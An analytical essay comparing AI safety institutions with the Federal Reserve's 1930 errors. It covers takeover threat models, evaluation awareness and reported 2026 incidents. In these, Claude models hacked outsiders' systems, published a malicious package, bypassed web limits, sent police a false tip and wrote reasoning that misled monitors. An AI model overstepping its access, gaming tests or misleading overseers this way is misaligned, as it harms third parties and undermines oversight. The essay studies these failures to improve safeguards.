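The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave one of the most careful versions of the takeover account in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He breaks it into steps, starting with the claim that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and will have strong incentives to do so. Systems that look good enough to deploy will be much easier to build than systems whose goals are safe. Some deployed systems will seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and they may succeed so widely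 that humanity permanently loses control. Carlsmith multiplied his estimates for each step and got about 5 percent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. Someone who doubts any one step can reject the conclusion, and much of the debate is about how hard it is to build systems with safe goals.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without AI rebelling. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in culture. If AI does these things more cheaply, institutions can drift away from human interests even while every AI system does what its owner asked. Competition would put any company or country that held back at a disadvantage.

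This danger would be hard to add to OpenAI's main list. It is plausible and new, and it may be irreversible, but nobody has a way to track it by testing a single model. A loss of political influence might also cause no deaths or financial losses for a long time. The main objection is that people who see it happening could vote, legislate or organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these ways of resisting would themselves be weakening.

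Other critics think that attention to future catastrophes distracts from what companies are already doing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They pointed to exploited workers, the taking of people's data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They hold the people and companies that build and deploy these systems responsible, and want regulators to demand transparency and accountability now. Their case has the advantage of not depending on forecasts, but it does not show that the forecasts are wrong, and a government could act on both present harms and future risks.

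In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. They doubt that a developer can make a model safe against misuse, since the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. An email asking someone to click a link looks much the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief. So they would put most defences outside the model, in spam filters and software security for example, and make society more resilient instead of restricting who can build AI. They worry about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, which AI companies' safety thresholds mostly leave out.

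AI capabilities have advanced very fast since they wrote, and the events at OpenAI in August are some evidence against treating control of AI systems as an ordinary engineering problem. But their argument about adoption concerns the economy more than the models, so large gains in test scores do not refute it.

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it cannot help a novice make a weapon and behaves well throughout. Someone who worries mainly about misuse has reason to be less worried. A reader persuaded by Carlsmith would want to know whether the model would behave the same way if it had real power and no one were watching. Kulveit and colleagues would care less about the test than about how many jobs and decisions pass to the model after release. Gebru and her co-authors would ask whose data and labour went into it, and Narayanan and Kapoor would look at the hospitals, banks and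 offices that use it.

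## Could AI safety bodies make the same mistake?

The Fed's history suggests an argument that would apply to any body guarding against a danger it cannot observe directly:

1. AI safety bodies act on a theory of the danger.
2. They use the theory to choose their gauges.
3. Those gauges can read safe while the danger is rising.
4. When something goes wrong, staff can explain it and keep the theory.
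5. Evidence too strong to explain away may come only after the harm is done.

If all five premises are true, an AI safety body could become locked into a mistaken theory and find out too late. How likely this is depends on how misleading its gauges are and how quickly someone notices. The AI companies' own incident reports from 2025 and 2026 contain a fair amount of evidence on both.

### What the tests looked for

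These bodies work from a theory of the danger, and the companies publish theirs. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm that people intend, or milder faults such as flattering users or writing code that works only on the test cases.

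These exclusions make sense in a report about sabotage. But testers who start from that definition will mainly look for a model with dangerous aims, and may pay less attention to one that does damage because it goes too far to finish its task. The worst damage Anthropic has reported from its own models happened this way.

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an email account and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them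 leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It regularly ran hacking exercises, but never one that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Testers can learn from ordinary exercises how well a model solves problems that have a permitted solution, but very little about what it does when there is none.

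Researchers can also start with failures and develop theories from them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic presented cases of AI agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human stand-in. It wanted "concrete anchor points" for threat models that had been abstract until then. Starting with failures makes it easier for observations to change the theory, but researchers can only observe faults that models already have.

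### Tests that a model recognises

A company can test a model only in situations that it sets up, and a capable model can often tell that they are tests. For example, the emails may come from an invented firm, or someone may have left a password in plain sight along with a reason to steal it. This is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is not necessarily plotting anything, because it may have learned in training that such scenarios call for good behaviour.

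Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's output had often included remarks that a scenario looked like a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

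An invented example shows how much this can matter. A company thinks there is a 20 percent probability that its new model is dangerous. A safe model would pass the company's test 95 percent of the time. A dangerous one usually recognises the test and behaves well, so it passes 90 percent of the time. If D means that the model is dangerous, Bayes' rule gives

P(D | pass) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94 ≈ 0.19

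The pass lowers the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 19. A fail would raise it to 33 percent, so the company learns much more from a fail than from a pass. Ten independent passes would bring the probability down to about 13 percent, but a model that recognises one version of a test will probably recognise the next, so the actual drop is likely to be smaller.

A score can also improve while the danger stays the same. Suppose the dangerous model passes 95 percent of the tests it recognises and 30 percent of the others. If it recognises half of them, it passes about 63 percent overall. A later version that is just as dangerous but recognises 92 percent of the tests will pass 90 percent. Someone comparing the two versions would conclude that safety had greatly improved, much as Fed officials concluded that money was easy when banks repaid their loans in 1930.

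The best recent measurements come from Anthropic's study of the summer incidents, for which it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might not act this way on the real internet, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result outside the simulation.

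However, a model's statements about being in a test are poor evidence of what it would do in reality. Mythos 5 had also stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems on the internet. When researchers edited the record to make the environment look more real, the model acknowledged more possible harm and continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output piece by piece without the history, were much more likely to judge it real. Mythos 5 did harm while saying it was in a test, whereas people usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises one.

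Another gauge is the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which monitors read for signs of trouble. This gauge is getting weaker as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A transcript with nothing alarming in it is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was a year ago.

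There is good evidence that the measures AI safety bodies use can indicate that a system is safe when it isn't, but nobody has shown that this happens most of the time.

### How Anthropic explained the incidents

When Anthropic first disclosed three of the incidents, on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. On that account, someone had left a connection open and Claude had attacked real targets, believing they were part of the exercise. The evidence for this belief was Claude's own written reasoning.

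Anthropic withdrew this explanation on 9 September. It had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that Anthropic should not have made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The July explanation was convenient because it attributed most of the fault to the wiring, but the company publicly corrected it in less than six weeks.

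The revised account also protects an existing theory to some extent. Anthropic calls the incidents serious but denies that they represent a new kind of misalignment, because it had described biased reasoning and recklessness before. A Fed official could similarly treat a deeper slump as more of the liquidation he already expected. But Anthropic also says it looked for cooperation between AI agents, goals beyond the assigned task and attempts to evade oversight, and found none. Its theory could therefore have failed, whereas liquidationists had no depth of slump in mind that would have refuted theirs.

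By December, Lindsey had included attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the recent behaviour of Claude and other AI systems. A company that treats each such discovery as a worse case of a familiar problem could still repeat the liquidationists' mistake.

Several checks can also fail together if they rely on the same misleading account. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, looking for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to misclassify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did much better in the same study.

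### Forms on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several smaller incidents. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

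According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 used one of the forms to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Its job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

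Published threat models covered this only loosely. The false tip was not sabotage as Anthropic defines it, because it did not contribute to a later catastrophe, and nobody was misusing the model. It was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk under California's law. Anthropic knew its models could be reckless and had said so in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes with each model. But it seems to have had no reason to look for recklessness in a dull task that involved filling in web forms.

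*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. After the summer incidents, Anthropic had already added tests for the behaviour itself, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

The British institute had also stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had enabled that access on purpose. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

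Cutting a test's connection to the internet protects outsiders, but it probably makes the test less reliable. A model working in a simulated web has more clues that it is being tested, so the results may be less representative of what it does elsewhere.

### Training that changes behaviour only locally

Companies train models on examples of good behaviour, hoping the models will also behave well in situations the examples don't cover. On 3 December Lindsey wrote that this alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

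Researchers had foreseen the general danger. A year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote that he thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Lindsey's post added the practical finding that one of the main remedies was weaker than its users had hoped.

If training often works only in situations similar to its examples, good test scores become harder to interpret. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) described how Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. Claude found a fix for each without making the models less capable. That is impressive, but it also means that a company can now raise such scores more or less at will. The models may not behave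 better in situations unlike the benchmarks, and Anthropic itself calls the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" to measure.

Other evidence is more encouraging. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness improved its results on several alignment benchmarks that the training had not targeted. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with public models and data. It found the same result on a small OpenAI model but much weaker ones on other models, perhaps because its synthetic data was not good enough or the newer models had less room to improve. Good behaviour can evidently spread beyond the training examples, but it is still unclear how reliably it does so.

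Lindsey's team changed its research in response to this and other problems. It had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now puts more work into catching misbehaviour a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of incidents. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. The two rival teams publicly cut back a favoured programme within about a year of each other, so they do not look locked in, at least about their methods.

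### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and reported that the American government's newer post-quantum standards do not share them.

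The threat models had covered part of this. OpenAI's framework already had thresholds for hacking ability, and both companies were testing for cryptographic ability because they thought it might be dangerous. These checks gave a correct warning before any known harm, which counts against the analogy with the Fed.

But the published frameworks mostly treat danger as something a model can do once people have access to it, which a company can contain by withholding the model or adding safeguards. Once researchers have a mathematical discovery, locking up the model does not remove the danger, because the knowledge is dangerous by itself. Nor can a vendor fix the problem by correcting a few lines of code, since everyone who relies on the weak method has to switch to another. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which also suggests that a third could.

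Afterwards, the companies restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret and tightened security around their most capable models. They are adding safeguards to stop models, including internal ones, from helping to attack widely used cryptography. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. The statement contains no new threshold for mathematical discoveries, but it would be unfair to conclude much from that on the day of the announcement.

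### How long correction took

Anthropic found the hacking incidents because a competitor had found one first. According to Android Authority, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Nine days later, it published its first three incidents.

The review missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed another set of runs in which Claude had reached the internet. That set included a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude look more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

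For about seven months, Anthropic had a record of its own model breaking into outsiders' systems, but nobody there had thought to look for it. This is probably the closest parallel yet to the bank figures from which the Fed could have calculated the money stock. Unlike the Fed, Anthropic changed its explanation, its tests and its security within weeks of looking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that can block a model's attempt to probe its test environment before the action runs, and then alert a human.

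These incidents were also small enough to learn from. Some of the dangers on the official lists may not appear in a small form first. A model that intended to seize power, for example, would have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so one would expect a long quiet period. The premise about late correction is strong for dangers of that sort, but the events of 2026 mostly count against it for reckless behaviour in tests.

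### Where the comparison with the Fed fails

By 1930 the Fed had been running for over fifteen years under a statute that embodied its doctrine, and its officials had used the borrowing gauge through most of the 1920s. AI safety bodies have had much less time to grow attached to a doctrine or a measure. Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in May 2025, in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude 4. This short history also has a drawback, because nobody has compared alignment tests with a long record of how models behaved afterwards, whereas the borrowing gauge had at least seemed to work through two recessions.

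AI safety bodies are also more numerous and more independent of one another. The twelve Reserve Banks shared a law, a market and most of their indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, the British institute answers to a different government, and METR sells no models. This independence made a practical difference in 2026, as the Hugging Face disclosure showed. But their errors are not fully independent, because companies copy each other's frameworks and lawmakers copy the companies. All four of Anthropic's incidents also took place in exercises built by the same outside partner.

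The harm a mistaken theory does also depends on the institution's power. Only the Fed could buy securities on the scale the country needed, so the whole country suffered from its mistake. The British institute cannot impose a wrong theory on anyone, and a company, another government or an outside researcher may still notice the danger. As an adviser, it would do harm mostly by reassuring the people who could act. A company's mistaken theory is more dangerous because the company decides what to train and release.

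The companies have also been more willing than the Fed to act before they were sure. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on its AI Safety Level 3 protections as a precaution. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that if the company might need the protections soon, it needed them now. Most Fed governors in 1930 treated uncertainty as a reason to save their resources for later.

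AI also changes faster than banking did between the wars. Banking in 1930 worked much as it had in 1921, so a theory that fitted one slump had some chance of fitting the next. AI companies release new models every few months, and a finding about one may be wrong about its successor. This makes it harder to hold on to an old doctrine out of habit, but it also means that evidence goes out of date and that an indicator can stop working before anyone has checked it.

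AI safety bodies have far fewer outcomes to learn from than the Fed did, which is an important disadvantage. Fed officials could see prices, output and bank failures every month. AI safety bodies have no monthly index of how close the world is to an AI catastrophe, and the lack of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than people may think. Suppose that companies have released thirty highly capable models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 9.5 percent risk, the chance of getting through all thirty would still have been about 5 percent (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the clean record would rule out only risks above about 9.5 percent per release, which is far higher than anyone should accept.

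These differences make AI safety bodies fairly unlikely to repeat the Fed's failure. A repeat would require years of near agreement despite plentiful contrary data, and AI safety bodies have neither that agreement nor that much data. A shorter blind spot shared by several companies is more plausible. Because the technology changes so fast, even a year of looking for the wrong danger might be long enough to do harm.

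### Theories that follow politics or money

Frequent changes to an institution's theory of the danger protect it only if they are based on evidence. A body that changes its theory whenever a new minister or competitor appears avoids getting stuck with one theory without learning from experience.

American policy shows some signs of this. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes officials reacting to one narrow security concern after another, often with restrictions they later partly withdraw. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about hacking. By Leicht's account, when the administration felt left out of decisions, it imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. Incidents are evidence, and governments should respond to them, but if officials build their theory of the danger from whichever scare last reached a cabinet member,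 it may have large gaps.

Leicht also explains how a political shift can become locked in. As oversight moves to the intelligence agencies, more of the important information becomes classified. The agencies can then argue that only they know enough to do the work, and outsiders cannot check whether they are right. This has not fully happened so far. Leicht says the government's civilian testing center made an unlikely recovery after it had seemed close to its end, and thinks that being good at the work helped.

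Commercial pressure is the other worry. In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, saying that its rivals would carry on. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the company in an article on the institute's website as shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Anthropic's stated reason could also be true, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive weighed more.

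By Bayes' rule, someone who responds only to evidence cannot expect his beliefs to move in a particular direction on average. In the example of the test, there is a 94 percent chance of a pass, which lowers the probability of danger slightly, and a 6 percent chance of a fail, which raises it a lot. The average equals the starting probability: 0.94 × 0.191 + 0.06 × 0.333 ≈ 0.20. This gives outsiders a rough check on a company. If they can reliably predict that it will loosen its rules whenever a rival catches up, it is responding to something other than evidence.

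By that standard the record is mixed. Companies have both added dangers to their lists and removed them, and OpenAI stopped expensive training in August 2026 when a test gave a worrying result. Anthropic has weakened its promises about what it would do alone. The standard works better for beliefs about the danger than for promises, because a company can reasonably change its promises when its competitors change.

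### The charge that the field is already locked in

Some critics believe the AI safety field has already made the Fed's mistake by focusing on the wrong danger and defending that focus. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have set the acceptable level of risk themselves, justifying this with an arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks. They point out that in older fields, engineers measured the risk and society decided how much to accept. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

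AI companies seldom commit to a number like that, and they usually judge their own models. Khlaaf has also complained that, from the start, Anthropic's policy paid too much attention to distant catastrophes and too little to present harm, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government.

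The incidents of 2026 only partly support these critics. A misconfigured test environment is the kind of fault that traditional safety engineers look for, and Anthropic believes the break-ins would not have happened if its environments had been properly isolated. But the more alarming threat models are much harder to call speculative than they were in April 2025, now that models have attacked real companies on their own and found weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet security. Khlaaf and West's point about who should decide still stands, but following it would not by itself protect anyone from a wrong theory, since an elected Congress wrote the real bills doctrine into law in 1913.

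People who fear losing control of AI make nearly the opposite complaint. They worry that safety teams make progress on the faults of today's models and mistake this for progress on the danger. Anthropic, for instance, has reported much better results on its earlier tests of whether a model would resort to blackmail. A future model could do well on every such test and still be dangerous if it is capable enough to recognise the tests or wait to misbehave. Hubinger's essay supports this complaint from inside a leading company, because he is pleased with current models but does not think this settles the matter.

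An obvious objection is that a worry which no good result can reduce has the same weakness as liquidationism, which no slump could refute. Hubinger's view makes a prediction that could turn out false, but waiting to find out is dangerous if he is right. People who share his view could make it easier to test by saying in advance what would reassure them. For example, they might be reassured if a model far more capable than today's kept behaving well when it had strong evidence that nobody was testing it and something to gain by misbehaving.

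## Safeguards that put the theory to the test

People who fear future AI models more than today's could say in advance what would reassure them. An institution can likewise write down what it expects to see if its whole account of the danger is right, and which observations would count against it. Fed officials in 1930 never did this, so no slump, however deep, could count against their doctrine.

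### Written predictions

The modern Fed publishes its officials' forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates every quarter. *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s* (Eggertsson and Kohn, 2023) describes a case in which the forecasts failed and the doctrine changed. In December 2015 unemployment was 5 percent, and officials thought it could not stay much below 4.9 percent without pushing up prices. They forecast that inflation, then below the Fed's 2 percent target, would reach it within a few years, and they began raising interest rates. By July 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.7 percent and inflation was still under 2 percent. Because officials had published numerical forecasts, they could hardly say they had expected this. A consensus grew among policymakers that the rate rises had been a mistake.

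The Fed of 1931 never made a correction like that. But officials can learn from a failed forecast that their theory is wrong without learning which theory is right. Fed officials concluded that a tight labour market had very little effect on inflation. Eggertsson and Kohn cite growing evidence that the effect becomes much stronger once the market is tight enough, and nothing between 2015 and 2019 had tested that.

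Forecasts also lose their value when they turn into goals. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, find that Fed officials' median forecast for inflation two or three years ahead is almost always 2 percent, the Fed's target. When such a forecast is wrong, nobody treats the miss as evidence against a theory. Steil has also argued that officials who publish interest rate forecasts then have a reason to vote for those rates, even after newer data have discredited the forecasts.

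Tracking the accuracy of estimates would help with both problems. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* asks the Fed to publish the track record of its estimates and to admit when its indicators failed to give timely warning. That record is poor for the output gap, a guide the Fed uses that measures the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. Over three decades, estimates made at the time were off by an average of 1.2 percentage points. In nearly one in five quarters they had the wrong sign, so an economy producing more than it could sustain appeared to be producing less, or the reverse.

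An AI safety institute could begin with a single page of predictions. This invented entry tests an assumption behind most frontier safety frameworks:

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | A model that behaves well in pre-release tests behaves about as well in ordinary use |
| Gauge | Cases in which the model enters a computer system without permission, in 10,000 agent sessions drawn at random from real use |
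| Number | The institute expects about 2 cases, and 7 or more count against the claim |
| Date | 30 June 2027 |
| Consequence | The institute stops citing pre-release tests as evidence that a model is safe, tells ministers within 14 days, and publishes a new threat model within 90 |
| If no data arrive | The institute marks the claim "untested" and repeats this in every later report that relies on it |

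The number 7 comes from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. If the true average is 2 cases, the count will reach 7 less than once in 200 tries. If the model is five times worse, with an average of 10, the count will reach 7 about 87 percent of the time. A count of 7 or more multiplies the odds against the claim by about 190, and a lower count multiplies the odds in its favour by almost 8. The institute learns something from either result, unlike an official who watched only the Fed's borrowing gauge.

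The last row of the table matters in Britain, where the institute has no legal right to a company's data. The entry tests only for recklessness, so a model waiting for a good opportunity to seize power would probably pass. Testing for that danger would require a different entry. An institute that wanted to avoid embarrassment could also defeat the test by writing 70 instead of 7, so someone with no stake in the result should approve the number before the data come in.

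AI companies come close to doing this. Their frameworks set thresholds for models but contain much less about what would show that the company had chosen the wrong ones. California's SB 53 gives companies an obvious place to explain this. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a large developer's framework must describe how the company updates it, "including any criteria that trigger updates", though the word "any" allows a company to have no such criteria.

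### Gauges chosen by a rival

A prediction tests a theory only if someone measures the right thing. A rival gauge is a measurement chosen by people who hold a different theory and published regularly by the institution. If Irving Fisher had chosen the Fed's rival gauges in the summer of 1931, they would have shown a shrinking money stock and real interest rates above 10 percent, alongside the low borrowing that reassured the Fed. Officials could still have explained those figures away, but they would have had to do so publicly every month, to a Congress that could see the same figures.

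The best evidence that such safeguards work is the St. Louis Reserve Bank's money statistics of the 1960s, which helped keep a rival theory in circulation inside the Fed until Paul Volcker used part of it. That took about two decades, so such safeguards may be too slow.

The Fed had another chance to use a rival gauge in 2021. It was waiting for employment to recover to its maximum, and judged that it still fell short. Economists who suspected otherwise compared job vacancies with the number of unemployed people. The two measures differed partly because the pandemic had moved spending from services to goods. Many people had to look for work in a different industry, so employers could be short of workers even while many people were unemployed. Eggertsson and Kohn argue that the Fed underestimated how tight the labour market was, and that this delayed its response to inflation. Other economists,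 including Ben Bernanke, give labour shortages less weight in the early part of the surge. The rival gauge was probably useful, but it would have given officials only part of the explanation for inflation.

Vacancy figures were public in 2021, so publication alone isn't enough. By August 2025 the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, was citing the ratio of vacancies to unemployment among the signs of a stable labour market. Giving the ratio that standing before the surge would have been more useful.

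Some measures have a built-in theory that even their users may forget. To find the trend in inflation, the Dallas Reserve Bank calculates a "trimmed mean", which drops the largest and smallest price changes each month and averages the rest. It drops more from the top than from the bottom, because for decades the prices of goods kept falling relative to services. That pattern has since changed, and Brookings estimates that from 2021 the measure understated the trend by perhaps a third of a percentage point. Collecting the same prices more often would barely help, because sampling error accounts for only a few percent of the variation around the trend. Economists would learn more from recording the price and quantity in each transaction, which no American statistical agency does systematically. They could then better distinguish a shortage, which raises prices while people buy less, from a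 surge in demand, which raises prices while people buy more.

Anthropic had a similar problem with the new monitors that would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. Running them on ten times as many transcripts would not have helped, because the model's reasoning would still have misled them.

A page with many gauges creates a new problem, because people can choose the one they like. *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Warsh, 2026) gave two official measures of American inflation without food and energy, one running at about 3.2 percent and the other at 2.4. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, was arguing for higher interest rates and treated inflation as too high. An official who wanted lower rates could have quoted only the lower figure.

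Suppose an AI model is dangerous, and each of five independent gauges has a 30 percent chance of missing this. The chance that at least one gauge reads safe is 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵), so anyone who may choose a gauge afterwards can usually find one that is reassuring. Acting on any single alarm would instead flag too many safe models. If each gauge gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models, 41 percent of safe models will set off at least one. A rule that two alarms out of five start an investigation would catch 97 percent of dangerous models and flag only 8 percent of safe ones. Real gauges share some of their flaws, so the rule would do worse in practice. The institution still has to set the rule before it sees the readings.

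In 2026 AI bodies have parts of this safeguard. The British institute still measures self-copying, to which Anthropic and OpenAI now give lower priority, and METR has judged Anthropic's automated research threshold differently from the company. Anthropic also publishes figures on its own research, but these are a weaker example because the company chose them. None of these bodies regularly publishes a page of figures chosen by its critics. If one did, the critics might ask for figures that require no access to a model. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors might want the share of an organisation's decisions in which staff accept an AI's recommendation unchanged, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor might prefer to know how long banks and hospitals take to recover from attacks that used AI.

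### Planned comparison

Even an honest institution with good measurements sees only the results of its own policy, as the Fed did with its small purchases in 1931. Two bodies with different policies can overcome this limit by agreeing beforehand to record the same outcomes in the same way, so that their results can be compared.

The Mississippi comparison is good evidence that such data can separate the effect of a policy from other influences. But nobody planned it, and historians worked out the answer more than seventy years later. If the Atlanta and St. Louis Reserve Banks had agreed in 1929 to compare bank suspensions each month, officials could have had a rough answer by the spring of 1931.

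Comparing institutions is a poor test of their policies when they all do the same thing. *Pandemic and War Inflation*, by three Fed economists (Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman 2025), examines how central banks with different mandates handled the inflation that followed the pandemic. It found that they responded in much the same way, so it is hard to tell whether a different policy would have worked better. The countries also differed in ways that complicate the comparison. American government support was exceptionally large, at nearly 25 percent of GDP, while Europe suffered more from the loss of Russian energy. Prices rose more where governments spent more, but one country's spending can also raise prices in the countries it trades with, which makes its effects harder to isolate.

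AI companies differ in policy, and they have far more runs to count than the Fed had recessions. Suppose one company trains its models on hacking exercises with no permitted solution, another relies on monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and both agree to count break-ins into outsiders' systems. Anthropic's first review in July found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 21 per million. If one policy leaves the rate there and the other halves it, each company needs about 1.14 million runs, roughly eight times as many as Anthropic reviewed, before the difference reaches two standard errors. The expected counts would then be about 24 and 12, and the standard error of their difference would be the square root of 24 + 12, which is 6. In practice both companies would need more runs than that, because incidents come in clusters, as Anthropic's did.

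No AI company appears to have made such an agreement. The nearest thing to shared outcome data is the incident reporting that some American states now require.

### What the law counts as an incident

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a limit of 72 hours, starting when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a lawyers' summary. In both states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours.

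The two laws define an incident in the same words, which is a good start for anyone who wants to compare. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if someone is hurt
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines that term
- loss of control of a model, if someone is hurt
- a model's deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

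The most informative events of 2026 seem to fall outside all four. In the Mythos 5 break-in, nobody was hurt, the damage was far below a billion dollars, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. The false tip to the Philadelphia police does not fit either, so neither state's deadline would have made Anthropic report it sooner. The weaknesses in cryptography also fall outside the four because they involved no harm and no deception. In each case the companies told the public or the authorities, though the incident rules do not seem to have required it.

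So the definition mostly covers harms that lawmakers already expected. Three of the four categories apply only after somebody has suffered harm. The fourth can apply earlier, but only when a model deceives its maker, the one warning sign that existing threat models emphasise. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

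Lawmakers had reasons to be strict about what companies must report. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so companies need to know what the law requires them to report. A vague duty to report anything odd would also overwhelm a small state office with reports. Anthropic's own search this year, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look.

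Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for later regulation, but the evidence will be thin for that purpose. California will publish yearly reports from January 2027 and New York from January 2028, but both states will anonymize and combine the incident figures, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether companies with one policy have fewer incidents than companies with another. They also won't know how many sessions the incidents came from, so they can't tell whether three incidents came from a careful company with a billion sessions or a careless one with a thousand.

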